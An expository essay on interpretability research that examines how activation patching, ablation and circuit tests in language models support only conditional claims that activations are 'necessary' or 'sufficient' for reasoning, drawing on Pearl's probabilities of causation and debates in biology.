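# Necessary and Sufficient Activations for Reasoning in Language Models: What the Evidence Can Establish

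## What does it mean for an activation to be necessary or sufficient?

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. To make each prediction, it computes millions of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these activations to explain what the model does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as reverse engineering the network into algorithms and concepts that people can understand.

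Researchers want to know which activations matter when a model reasons, for instance when it combines two facts to reach a third. They can overwrite an activation, and if the right answer disappears, they usually call that activation "necessary". They can also supply an activation to a run that lacked it, and if the right answer appears, they usually call it "sufficient". In logic, both words describe relations that hold without exception. No experiment on a network supports so strong a claim, so in this research the words need a weaker, explicitly stated meaning.

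### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the prompt, it looks up a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

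Each layer contains attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to the current token and every earlier one, takes a weighted mixture of information from their residual streams, and adds the result to the current position's stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the product to the stream. Each number the non-linear function produces is the output of one neuron. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, which completes one forward pass. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and starts another pass.

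Training sets the weights in those matrices, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations exist only during a forward pass and change with the input. An activation can be anything from one neuron's output to the whole residual vector at some layer. Each component adds its output to the residual stream rather than replacing what is already there, so an experimenter can remove one head's contribution and leave the earlier ones in place.

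Most neurons don't stand for a single concept. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. A leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, meaning its own pattern across many neurons. An *n*-dimensional space has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Using these directions causes some interference between concepts, which a network can tolerate if most concepts are absent most of the time.

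To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned stock. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, give the standard form. The autoencoder turns a residual-stream vector $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation of $h$:

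$$z = \phi\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_f z_f\, w_f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and the two $b$ terms are learned, and $\phi$ is a function that keeps most entries at zero. Each $w_f$ is a direction in the residual stream, called a feature, that researchers treat as one concept. The autoencoder for one of the models in that study has 16,384 features at a single layer. Treating a direction as a concept is a hypothesis. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that training finds a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the data well, but this doesn't show that it is the only such set.

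### Silent reasoning and written reasoning

A model given the prompt "The currency of the country whose capital is Lima is the" may produce "sol" as the next token. If it reasoned its way to that answer, some activation in the middle layers represented Peru, although the word never appeared. This silent reasoning takes place within one forward pass. The model may instead have stored a direct association between Lima and the sol, in which case there was no intermediate step to find.

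If the question is instead what 12 pens cost at 3 pens for 2 dollars, the model may write "12 pens make 4 groups of 3, and 4 times 2 is 8" before it answers. Researchers call this a chain of thought. Every token in it becomes input to later forward passes, so the model can read the "4" again, whereas "Peru" existed only as an activation. An experiment that erases an activation therefore tests something different in the two cases. The model also needs a forward pass to write each token of the chain, and that pass may itself involve silent steps.

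### From logic to intervention

In logic, X is necessary for Y when Y is impossible without X, and sufficient for Y when X guarantees Y. So whenever X is necessary for Y, Y is sufficient for X. In the example from *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness*, being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor, and being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried. Both claims follow from the definition of "bachelor". Ordinary speech is looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of needing a key to open a locked front door, which is true as long as "open" means opening it in the normal, non-violent way.

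*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The usual test of necessity is ablation, which means overwriting an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input to remove its information. To test sufficiency, the review proposes running the model on an input that lacks the relevant information and patching in the activation from an input that has it.

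That test doesn't match the definition it comes with, because the rest of the network is also active during the patched run, and the later layers process what they receive as usual. The test supports only a weaker claim, that supplying the activation produces behaviour that was absent without it, while a stated set of other components keeps running. Likewise, an activation is necessary in the interventional sense if changing or removing it breaks the behaviour, for a stated set of inputs and a stated replacement value.

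Written out, a necessity result is a difference between two averages,

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}[m] - \mathbb{E}_{D}[m \mid do(a := r)]$$

where $D$ is the set of inputs, $m$ the measure of success, $a$ the activation and $r$ the value that replaces it. The notation $do(\cdot)$ marks an action by the experimenter, as opposed to a value the network reached by itself. A sufficiency result reverses the subtraction and uses inputs on which the behaviour was absent.

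Whether an activation counts as necessary or sufficient can depend on what replaces it, how the effect is measured, which prompts are tested, and what the rest of the model can do. Suppose an experimenter overwrites the "Peru" activation in the Lima prompt. If the replacement comes from a prompt about Tokyo, the model may answer "yen"; if it is a row of zeros, the model may produce nonsense for reasons largely unrelated to Peru. If the probability of "sol" falls by half but "sol" is still the top token, the activation was necessary for the original probability but not for the answer. On prompts where the model had memorised the city and its currency together, the overwrite may have no effect. Patching "Peru" into another prompt yields "sol" only because later layers can get from the country to the currency. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues,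 2026) treats this dependence on measurement as the basis for all its other principles, noting that patching results vary with the corruption procedure and the evaluation metric. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about a model's refusal of harmful requests. If editing an activation changes how often the model refuses, the experimenter has learned that this edit matters under the tested conditions, but hasn't found *the* refusal mechanism or learned what will happen with a new kind of attack.

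### Counting the cases

Experiments rarely give all-or-nothing results, so definitions that allow degrees are useful. Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* supplies them for causes in general. Here $x$ means that the cause occurred, $y$ means that the effect occurred, and $x'$ and $y'$ mean that they did not. The notation $y_x$ means "the effect would occur if someone set the cause to present", and $y'_{x'}$ means "the effect would be absent if someone set the cause to absent".

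- The probability of necessity is $PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$. Among cases where cause and effect both occurred, it is the share in which the effect would have been absent without the cause.
- The probability of sufficiency is $PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$. Among cases where neither occurred, it is the share in which the cause would have brought about the effect.
- The joint form is $PNS = P(y_x, y'_{x'})$, the share of all cases in which the effect would follow the cause both ways.

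Pearl explains why we need to measure both necessity and sufficiency. The probability of sufficiency (PS) measures whether an active process can produce the effect, while the probability of necessity (PN) depends on whether anything else could have sustained it. For example, oxygen is necessary for a fire in a room, but people wouldn't normally cite it as the explanation.

Suppose an experimenter runs 100 invented prompts like the Lima one, all involving silent reasoning. In each ordinary run, an activation is either on or off, and the answer is either right or wrong. The experimenter then repeats each prompt with the activation switched to the opposite state.

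| Activation in the ordinary run | Answer in the ordinary run | Answer after the switch | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | right | wrong | 10 |
| on | right | right | 40 |
| on | wrong | wrong | 10 |
| off | wrong | right | 16 |
| off | wrong | wrong | 4 |
| off | right | right | 20 |

The activation was on and the answer right in 50 prompts, and switching it off spoiled 10 of them, so PN is 10/50, or 0.2. It was off and the answer wrong in 20 prompts, and switching it on repaired 16, so PS is 16/20, or 0.8. The joint figure counts the 10 and the 16 together out of all 100 prompts, which makes PNS 0.26. These numbers fit the identity that Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, state for the general case:

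$$PNS = P(x,y)\,PN + P(x',y')\,PS = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.26$$

So this activation is usually sufficient for the answer but seldom necessary, because on the 40 prompts in the second row the model has another route to the right answer. Adding an independent alternative cause can greatly lower PN, but Pearl proves that it leaves PS unchanged. An activation can therefore show a weak effect when ablated and still reliably produce the answer when it is on.

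Published experiments often report only average accuracy, which doesn't show how many individual answers changed. In the example, the model gets 70 prompts right normally, 60 with the activation off everywhere and 86 with it on everywhere. From those averages and the ordinary runs, Tian and Pearl's formulas place PN between 0.2 and 0.4. The drop from 70 to 60 could mean that the ablation made ten right answers wrong, or that it made twenty wrong and corrected ten others. The averages determine PN exactly only if switching the activation on never turns a right answer into a wrong one, a condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity.

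A doctor can't observe the same person on the same day both with and without a drug, but a researcher can run a fixed model on the same prompt with and without an edit, and count the individual cases in which the output changes. Joshi and colleagues still regard counterfactual claims about models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their concern is partly justified, because a second run shows how an edit changes the output for a given prompt, but not whether the edit removed "Peru" and nothing else.

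### Why accompaniment supports neither claim

Without the switching, we would have only the ordinary runs. In those runs, the model is right on 50 of 60 prompts (about 83%) when the activation is on and on 20 of 40 (50%) when it is off, so we might conclude that the activation helps.

But a different model could produce exactly the same ordinary runs even if switching the activation on or off never had any effect. For example, familiar wording in the question might both trigger the activation and make the question easy. The activation would then be a by-product, and PN, PS and PNS would all be zero. Tian and Pearl show that observation without intervention does not constrain PN or PS. It does constrain PNS, but in this example only to between 0 and 0.7. Pearl illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a garden sprinkler. Seeing that it is on lets you infer that the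 season is dry, but turning it on yourself does not.

The same reasoning applies to the most common way of reading a network. A researcher records activations and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as which country a prompt is about. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable, but the model may not use it. Joshi and colleagues argue that a successful probe for refusal justifies saying that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier concept could affect both the layer and the outcome.

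Hu and colleagues collect cases where decoding information from a system doesn't show that the system uses it. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from broad stretches of the visual system, but only a subset of those signals predicts how people categorise the object. Language models encode grammatical properties that their training task didn't require, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a property matters for behaviour. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, note that a model that handles both images and text can answer a question about a picture incorrectly even when the information needed to answer it can be decoded from the model's activations. They therefore also intervened on the concepts they had decoded, and found that this could redirect answers to multi-step reasoning questions.

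### The quarrel in biology

Biologists have already argued about these terms. They too remove or silence a part, such as a gene or a group of neurons, then add or stimulate it, and call the part "necessary and sufficient" if both manipulations work. A Nature editorial (2018) estimated that the phrase appears in about 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience alone. The editorial was a response to Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), who criticized the practice in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*. Having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for being a square, so each implies the other. A gene and the process it starts are not equivalent in this way, because other genes may be able to start the same process. Yoshihara and Yoshihara proposed that biologists write "indispensable and inducing" instead.

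Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that biologists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that takes a function away and one that adds it, and not as a definition. On their account, no biologist who calls a gene sufficient means that it would work in a test tube of water. This seems right but incomplete. They also concede that when an experimenter manipulates a population of neurons, some may account for the loss and others for the gain, so the phrase describes the population and not any single neuron. Similarly, ablating and restoring the same twenty attention heads in a language model doesn't show that any single head is both necessary and sufficient.

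Geneticists also distinguish permissive factors from instructive ones, a difference that "necessary" and "sufficient" don't capture. Petrol is permissive because a car needs it to run, but a full tank makes the car go no faster than a half-full one. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it makes the car go faster. Removing either one stops the car, so an activation could pass a necessity test merely because it keeps the model's computation in working order.

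Activity in a brain region can also be sufficient without being necessary. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus that several studies had found unnecessary for retrieving a memory. Activating it can still be sufficient for retrieval, which researchers relying on those studies alone might never have discovered. The paper argues that a region an animal can do without under one defined set of conditions may be important under others.

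Gomez-Marin's objection in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* is deeper, and better wording won't resolve it. When neuroscientists say that a circuit is sufficient for a cat to chase a mouse, they have shown only that activating the circuit was sufficient *for them* to produce the chase in an animal whose other conditions were already in place. Gomez-Marin would call such a circuit relatively sufficient and contingently necessary, and denies that even both results together explain the behaviour. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay similarly points out that sufficiency always depends on the rest of the system. A brainstem structure can't produce a mouse's cry without lungs, and neuroscientists usually can't measure the state of the circuits between the part they stimulate and the behaviour. In an open language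 model, researchers can record every activation in between, so they don't have that excuse for leaving the conditions unstated. This doesn't answer Gomez-Marin's objection, because a complete recording is not yet an explanation.

Some papers from 2026 explicitly adopt the modest reading. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* studies regions of input, not activations, and defines both terms only for how one fixed, trained predictor behaves under interventions on its input. Song and colleagues, whose experiments concern written chains of thought, call a set of features sufficient if activating it improves reasoning in a weaker language and necessary if suppressing it degrades reasoning in a stronger one. They say they use the terms operationally and do not claim logical necessity or sufficiency.

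Gemma-2-9B solved 177 of 311 mathematics problems in English. When Song and colleagues suppressed the features they had selected, it solved 168, 162 and 156 problems under three different selections. When they suppressed random features, it solved about 172. Suppressing the selected features did more damage than suppressing random ones, which is evidence that the model depends on them to some degree, but it still solved most of the problems it could solve before.

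## Which experiments test necessity and which test sufficiency?

Suppose a model answers "sol" to a prompt asking for Lima's currency and "yen" when the prompt names Tokyo. An experimenter can save activations from one run and copy them into the other, a technique called activation patching. One direction of copying tests necessity and the other tests sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions are not symmetric and that neither result implies the other.

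### Noising and denoising

Here the Lima prompt is the clean prompt and the Tokyo prompt is the corrupted one. To noise an attention head, the experimenter runs the model on the Tokyo prompt and saves the head's output, then runs it on the Lima prompt and overwrites the head's output with the saved value. The later layers compute as usual. If "sol" disappears, the head was necessary for it, at least for this pair of prompts. To denoise the head, the experimenter saves its output from the Lima run and writes it into the Tokyo run. If "sol" now appears, the head's output was sufficient to produce it while the rest of the model was still processing the Tokyo prompt.

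Researchers often measure the effect as a margin, the model's score for the right token minus its score for a wrong one (here, "sol" minus "yen"). Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer the margin to accuracy because many components each shift the scores a little, and accuracy changes only when the top answer does. But an edit that just damages the model may lower the wrong token's score and look like an improvement, so they advise checking the two scores separately.

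Both tests detect only components whose activity differs between the prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate components that process information about the person, but not those that make the model predict a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. Comparing prompts about Lima and Tokyo would likewise miss a head that makes the model predict a currency, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

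### Testing a whole set

Researchers usually noise or denoise one part at a time to find candidates, then test the proposed circuit as a whole. They can ablate every part of the circuit and check whether the behaviour breaks (a knockout test), or ablate everything else and check whether the behaviour survives (a keep-only test). As with a single activation, the result can depend on the replacement values.

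*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a keep-only test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. The test uses prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The full model scores the right name above the other name in 99.3% of cases, with an average margin of 3.56. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that seemed responsible for this behavior. They then replaced the outputs of all other heads with those heads' average outputs on similar sentences containing three unrelated names, but did not overwrite the MLP blocks. The margin fell by only 0.46, leaving 87% of the original. This supports the claim that the 26 heads are sufficient for most of the margin when the MLP blocks run normally.

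Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reran the test in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and found that the circuit matched the full model only on average. The score varied widely from prompt to prompt, and the circuit did not match the model on many of them.

An experimenter can also test a circuit by denoising, which means running the corrupted prompt and restoring the clean activations of every part of the circuit. Denoising and keep-only tests both test whether the circuit is enough. However, Miller and colleagues point out that in denoising the clean signal can leave the circuit and travel through other parts of the model, which a keep-only test prevents by ablating everything outside the circuit.

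Suppose one head writes "Peru" into the residual stream and a later MLP block turns "Peru" into "sol". If a researcher has found only the head and restores its output in the Tokyo run, the untouched MLP block still produces "sol", so the head passes. In a keep-only test, the researcher would overwrite the MLP block with its Tokyo value, and the head would fail. Restoring also helps the circuit because the saved activations come from an intact clean run and already include the effects of every earlier part, even those outside the circuit.

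The table sets out the tests. The last four rows follow the scheme of Miller and colleagues.

| Test | Model runs on | Saved beforehand | Overwritten | Result to look for | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | clean prompt | activation from the corrupted run | one part | right answer disappears | the part is necessary |
| Denoising | corrupted prompt | activation from the clean run | one part | right answer appears | the part is sufficient, with the rest running on the corrupted prompt |
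| Knockout | clean prompt | corrupted activations or averages (nothing, for zeros) | every part of the set | right answer disappears | the set as a whole is necessary |
| Keep-only | clean prompt | corrupted activations or averages (nothing, for zeros) | every part outside the set | right answer survives | the set is sufficient, with everything outside it fixed at replacement values |
| Restoring the set | corrupted prompt | clean activations | every part of the set | right answer appears | the set is sufficient, with everything outside it free to respond |
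| Restoring everything else | corrupted prompt | clean activations | every part outside the set | right answer stays absent | the set is necessary, because the other parts are not enough without it |

### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show why the direction matters. Components A and B feed into C, and only C connects directly to the output. Each component is on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

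Suppose first that C is on only if A *and* B are both on. Noising A turns it off, so C turns off and the behaviour breaks. Noising B or C also breaks the behaviour, so noising reveals all three components. Denoising A alone in the corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour because B is still off, and denoising B alone fails because A is still off. Of the three, only C restores the behaviour when denoised alone, so an experimenter who relied on denoising would miss A and B.

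Now suppose C is on if A *or* B is on. If we noise one component at a time, only noising C breaks the behaviour, because A and B can each keep C on without the other. Denoising either A or B turns C on, so this time denoising reveals all three components.

| | Noise A or B alone | Noise C | Denoise A or B alone | Denoise C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | breaks | breaks | no effect | restores |
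| C = A OR B | no effect | breaks | restores | restores |

In their passage on noising an OR gate, Heimersheim and Nanda mistakenly write that *denoising* found only one of the components. They must mean noising, because they then conclude that denoising works better for OR gates.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove the corrected result and add a third kind of gate, the ADDER, in which each input contributes its own amount to the total. Noising and denoising both recover all the inputs of ADDER gates. Noising also recovers all the inputs of AND gates but not of OR gates, and denoising does the reverse. The paper also shows that the smallest circuit that passes a keep-only test needs every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate, whereas the smallest set whose knockout breaks the behaviour needs every input of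 each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate. Two teams using different tests on the same model could therefore publish different circuits.

Even one team using one test can get different circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents the ACDC algorithm, which starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. It noises one connection at a time and permanently deletes it if the output barely changes. At an OR gate, it can delete whichever input it tests first and must then keep the other. Conmy and colleagues noticed in one of their experiments that the order of testing affected the result. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and found that the circuits varied less when they combined noising with denoising.

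### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

In a second invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" (its starting vector) to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of "Nobel" and "Peace" and raises the score of "Prize". No other part of the model affects the completion. The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

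Noising shows that both embeddings, the head's output and the neuron's output are necessary. Denoising shows that only the neuron's output is sufficient to restore "Prize". Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", and the neuron needs both, so it acts as an AND gate.

The neuron's saved activation comes from a clean run, so it already reflects the head's contribution. Restoring the answer with it therefore doesn't show that the neuron produces the answer alone. Any denoised activation carries the results of everything upstream of it. For example, copying the entire last-layer residual stream from the clean run would restore any answer but reveal nothing about how the model reached it.

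The experimenter can learn more by patching individual connections, so that only one component receives the altered value. Denoising two connections is enough to restore "Prize": the one from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron. The connection from the head to the neuron needs no patch, because the head now computes the right output and passes it on. When noising, the experimenter must leave all three connections clean to preserve "Prize" but can corrupt everything else. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that successful denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit through which all the needed information passes, and that the full circuit may be larger.

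### Two heads and a background

Each component in the logic gates is either on or off. Real attention heads add amounts to a running total, so the same head can be necessary in one setting and sufficient but not necessary in another.

Suppose heads A and B each add 2 to the correct answer's margin, and the model answers correctly when the margin is above 0. The rest of the model contributes a fixed amount, called the background.

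| Background | Both heads on | One head on | Both heads off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3, right | 1, right | −1, wrong | either head is sufficient, neither is necessary |
| −3 | 1, right | −1, wrong | −3, wrong | each head is necessary, neither is sufficient |

Heads A and B each add 2 in both cases, but they look like an OR gate with a background of −1 and an AND gate with a background of −3. "Necessary" and "sufficient" therefore describe a head together with its background, which includes the prompt, the other components and any edits the experimenter has already made. If a third head also adds 2, ablating it first moves the background from −1 to −3 and makes both A and B necessary, though neither was before. A knockout of A and a keep-only test of A also use different backgrounds, because the knockout leaves the other components intact and the keep-only test overwrites them.

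Reporting the margin as well as the answer helps, because in this example the margin shows a contribution of 2 per head in every row. It doesn't remove the problem entirely. Chen and colleagues sorted the connections of GPT-2 small into gates by comparing a circuit found by noising with one found by denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections are labelled AND only because the denoising search stopped earlier. To address this, they gave the two circuits about the same number of connections, which is sensible but still a convention.

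They then removed one or two connections at a time on the task with Mary and John. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, and removing a single OR connection did little. Removing two ADDER connections did considerably more damage than removing one. The result for single OR connections was almost guaranteed, because noising had missed those connections. A more informative finding is that OR connections nearly always came from components with the same function, while AND connections usually came from components with different functions.

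Breaking a behaviour by removing a set of components doesn't show that the model needed every member of the set. In the two-head example with a background of −1, ablating A and B together makes the answer wrong, so the pair is necessary, but neither head is necessary on its own. The knockout would still break the answer if an experimenter added a hundred idle heads to the set.

Wang and colleagues tested the members of their set separately. For each of the 26 heads, they looked for a group of other heads they could remove so that removing the head as well changed the margin further. In the example, A passes because removing it changes the margin once B is gone, while an idle head never passes. All 26 heads passed, though some changed the margin by only about 1% of its original value. This shows that each head contributes under some conditions, which is a weaker claim than saying each is necessary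 in the intact model.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit left out parts the model uses. A keep-only test can miss such parts, because if a model runs two identical circuits and combines them with an OR, either circuit passes alone. The researchers therefore removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then compared performance. The two performed similarly when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But a search for the worst case found groups of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The circuit was therefore incomplete, even though it included some heads that take over when others fail. The groups usually mixed heads of several types, and the researchers did not explain them.

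*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls it overdetermination when several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation may not help, because two equally small circuits can be interchangeable. The paper recommends more targeted interventions and, if these can't distinguish between the candidates, reporting every circuit that fits. The reporting rule seems right to me, though listing every candidate would be impractical in a large model.

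### Arithmetic neurons shared by symbols, text and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) ran both a keep-only test and a knockout on the same neurons in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They gave three Llama-3 models the same sums as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The models had to produce each answer as a single token, so the study concerns silent computation. For each format, they ranked MLP neurons by how much the answer changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with one from a different problem. They then selected the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

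They scored each edited model on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{bad}}}{s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}}}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for the right token divided by its highest score for any token. The "good" model is intact, and the "bad" model has every attention head and MLP neuron set to its average activation.

In the keep-only test on Llama-3-8B, faithfulness rose quickly as the researchers kept more of the shared neurons. For addition and subtraction, it approached the intact model's level with roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer, while for multiplication and division it rose more gradually. The paper also describes keeping only the top 200 neurons per layer for its later analyses, which is hard to reconcile with the upper end of that range. In the knockout test, faithfulness fell rapidly as the researchers ablated more of the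 shared neurons. Random sets of the same size did worse in the keep-only test, and ablating them had little effect in the knockout test.

These controls matter because the researchers ablated only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards and left all the attention heads and earlier layers intact. The "bad" model lacks these intact components, so an edited model might score above 0 even if the neurons it kept were useless. The random sets were tested with the same components intact, so they are the fairer comparison. Naganna and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the late MLP layers. Within those layers, the shared neurons as a group are necessary and sufficient for most of the measured performance on simple sums. The curves don't show that each neuron is necessary, or that the group could add two numbers without attention heads supplying them.

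In a third experiment, which used denoising, the researchers took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Since a probe could decode the answer from layer 19 onwards, the copied activations may have contained the finished answer instead of helping the model compute it.

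### Punctuation tokens in rule-based reasoning

*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested token positions instead of neurons. The researchers used short logic problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", which a model must label True, False or Unknown without writing out steps. GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model all did poorly at first, so the researchers trained them further on such problems until they reached 93–96% accuracy.

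Researchers tested whether punctuation was necessary by setting the residual stream to zero at every period and question mark, one layer at a time, and measuring accuracy. To test whether punctuation was sufficient, they kept those positions and set all the others to zero. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's twenty-four, and none of Gemma's. In three of Gemma's layers, it was sufficient but not necessary.

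The five layers in the GPT-2 test are the last five, so the earlier layers have already processed every word. The result shows that the information needed for the answer has reached the punctuation positions by then, not that the model can reason from punctuation alone. Part of the result may also be due to the question mark's position. It comes last in the example prompt, and a transformer normally produces its answer from the final position. If these models do so too, setting the question mark to zero in a late layer removes the activation that the answer is produced from, and any other final token would have been just as necessary.

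The results for GPT-2's layer 4 are harder to explain away. When Chauhan and colleagues set everything except the question mark to zero, accuracy was high. When they set only the periods to zero, keeping the question mark and all the words, accuracy was low. They suspected that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To check, they kept the question mark, left the periods at zero and brought back a growing share of the other tokens, from one in fifteen to four in five. Accuracy fell as the share grew. So the question mark was sufficient when everything else was set to zero, but the model also needed the periods when the ordinary words were present.

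## When does a harmful ablation overstate necessity?

In the punctuation experiments, the researchers set whole residual-stream vectors to zero and treated the drop in accuracy as a sign of necessity. But every ablation replaces an activation with another value, which the model then computes with, because later layers need an input of the same length. A wrong answer may mean that the ablation removed information the model needed, but it may also mean that the new value introduced misleading information or pushed later parts of the model into states they never reach on ordinary text.

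Replacing an activation can harm a model's performance by removing information or through the effects of the new value. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these "deletion" and "spoofing". Only harm from deletion is evidence that the model needed the information. Sometimes spoofing makes the model treat one prompt as another, as when an activation from the Tokyo prompt changes "sol" to "yen". In other cases, the new value conflicts with what the rest of the model has computed, and later activations become incoherent because the model wasn't trained on that combination.

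### Choosing a replacement value

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt chosen at random. An invented example shows how much the choice of replacement can matter.

Suppose a head outputs 7 on prompts about Lima and 3 on prompts about Tokyo, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. A later part of the model subtracts 5 and uses the result as the margin of "sol" over "yen". The head's output is therefore a constant 5 plus a useful part that depends on the city. The loss in the table is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives to the right currency, so lower is better.

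| Replacement | Value written | Margin of "sol" over "yen" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 or 3 | +2 for Lima, −2 for Tokyo | 0.13 |
| zero | 0 | −5 for both | 2.51 |
| mean | 5 | 0 for both | 0.69 |
| resample | 7 or 3 at random | +2 or −2, right half the time | 1.13 |

All three ablations remove the same fact, so losing it can't account for more than the smallest increase in the table, 0.57. Zeroing adds 2.38 because it also removes the constant 5, which makes the model answer "yen" with high confidence on every input. Resampling adds 1.00 because half the time the later part receives a clear signal for the wrong city.

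The mean does best here, but it can also be unlike any value the component produces, as the average of a "Peru" vector and a "Japan" vector might be. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats three objections to mean ablation: it can take the model outside its usual range of activations, it can change performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the model may rely on. The researchers used it anyway, partly because even one part of a stricter test was much harder for their circuits to pass.

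### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson begin with a question: how well could the model have done on this task without the component? Their answer is to search for the least harmful constant. Write $M(x)$ for the intact model's output on prompt $x$, and $M_A(x,a)$ for its output when the experimenter sets component $A$ to the value $a$. The replacement is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,L\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

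where $D$ is the set of prompts for the task and $L$ measures how far the ablated output is from the intact one. No formula gives $a^*$ directly. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains networks.

Since $a^*$ is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about which prompt the model is processing. The same is true of zeros, means and randomly drawn values, and Li and Janson prove that none of them can do less damage on average than $a^*$. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from fixed replacements, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best fixed replacement, which is $a^*$. Any extra damage from these other methods is therefore spoofing.

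They measured this in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, where the model picks a name in one forward pass, without writing out any reasoning. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So even under mean ablation, about two-thirds of a typical component's apparent importance came from the replacement value.

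Zero ablation does not inflate every component's importance by the same factor, because it also changes how components rank. As a benchmark, Li and Janson used replacement activations from the same sentence with different names, which keeps most of the prompt intact. The benchmark ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, about 0.83 with those from mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 with the one from zero ablation.

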